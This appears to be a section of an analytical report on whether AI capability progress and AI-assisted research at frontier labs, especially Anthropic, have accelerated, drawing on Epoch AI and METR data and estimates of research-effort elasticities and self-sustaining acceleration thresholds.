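### Has progress itself sped up?

Data on AI performance are much better than data on effort, so it is easier to test whether progress has accelerated than whether its elasticity to effort has changed. Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the break from the data and found that their capability index rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Their false-alarm rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

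With data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a similar change, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The earlier rate is based partly on scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain. Time horizons also started to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI used a more careful test that judges each curve by how well it predicts data it was not fitted to:

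1. Fit eight curves to the early part of the record. They range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.
2. Use each curve to predict later scores, and calculate its typical error over the next six months.
3. Add one more observation to the early part and repeat until the data run out.
4. Find the curve with the smallest average error, and check whether leaving out a few observations would change the winner.

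Epoch AI applied the test to its capability index, the log of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On all but WeirdML, the best statistical model had one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

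A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

This is good evidence that progress sped up on the other three measures. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so we can't tell whether there was one step up in 2024 or a gradual, ongoing acceleration. The test is also not completely blind, because people singled out reasoning models after seeing how well they performed.

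More recent scores favour a single step, at least for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The best score rose from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year.

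### Anthropic since October 2025

AI R&D at Anthropic may have accelerated again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a frontier lab so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

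Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

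Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5. These rates are rough because each is based on only two models. Some of the speedup came from Anthropic catching up with other labs, since Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5 was ahead of every other model at its release.

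When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The result also depends heavily on where one puts the break. In its own analysis in April 2026, Anthropic found that growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with a break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. With a break at the release of Opus 4.6 ten weeks later, growth rose 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate is higher because the later break left only two months of data after it. METR had six more months of data, but outsiders cannot repeat its analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR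 found most informative.

### Faster progress at a constant elasticity

Faster progress is evidence of a higher elasticity only if research effort, including the work that AI does, rose too little to explain it. A doubling in pace would not be enough by itself, even if it were certain. If λ is 1 and AI tools multiply a lab's effective research effort by 1.9, progress immediately becomes 1.9 times as fast, with λ, β and r all unchanged. If λ is 0.5, the tools would have to multiply effort by 3.6 for the same speedup.

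Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause.

Taken literally, these figures mean that AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's pace, and that progress without AI assistance would be 1.18 times as fast as before. Someone who measures effort by headcount might conclude that returns to research had nearly doubled, but most of that increase would disappear if AI's work were counted as effort. The 80 percent share attributed to AI is a guess, though, and the remaining 18 percent speedup is well within the uncertainty about the total acceleration.

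A direct measure of AI's research input would settle much of this, but labs have published only partial figures. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computation going to internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't infer from this how much effort grew. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started below 1 percent, and it could have started far lower.

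What matters for effort is the share it reached. If we weight inputs by spending, the growth of coding inference adds to the log of effort roughly as much as its share of research spending rises. If that share went from 0.05 to 5 percent, effort ended up about 5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If it went from 0.3 to 30 percent, effort ended up about 35 percent higher. Suppose the technology level and all other inputs kept tripling every year. The ratio of growth rates over those six months would then be 0.92 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, compared with 1 if we ignored coding inference. (This still leaves out improvements in the models, which let the same computation do more research.)

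The best scores at the frontier have risen steadily since 2024. When β is positive, research effort has to keep growing to maintain that pace. AI may have supplied part of the added effort, so the steady rise doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

### How much better models add to research

Self-improvement depends on r and on how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable. Progress can accelerate because this second effect gets stronger, even if r is constant.

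Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the response has to be. When the log of the technology level rises by 1, which is a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 6.5 points. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires

r × 6.5 × (rise in the log of research effort per index point) > 1

With r at 1, each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

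They calculate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

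This conclusion depends on r, which is uncertain. If effort only doubles each year, r is 1.6 and the threshold falls to just under 10 percent. If the technology level grows tenfold a year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold is about 7 percent, so a response of 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the response is only 4.4 percent per point, below all of these thresholds. Faster work by staff also raises total research effort by less than the survey figure, because research needs computation as well as labour.

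They think the response is probably increasing. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a test in which AI models and human researchers chose between research directions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. If r is constant but this response keeps rising, a regression on headcount will show an increasing elasticity to research effort.

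Most of the evidence on productivity is self-reported by staff. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Newer figures are higher but still disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, but considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

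Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this makes it plausible that researchers are more than twice as productive. If programming used to take half of their time, and each line of code required a fixed amount of other work, such as planning experiments, then even instant programming could only double the amount of code. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work limited them less than this, unless much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and one reply describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.
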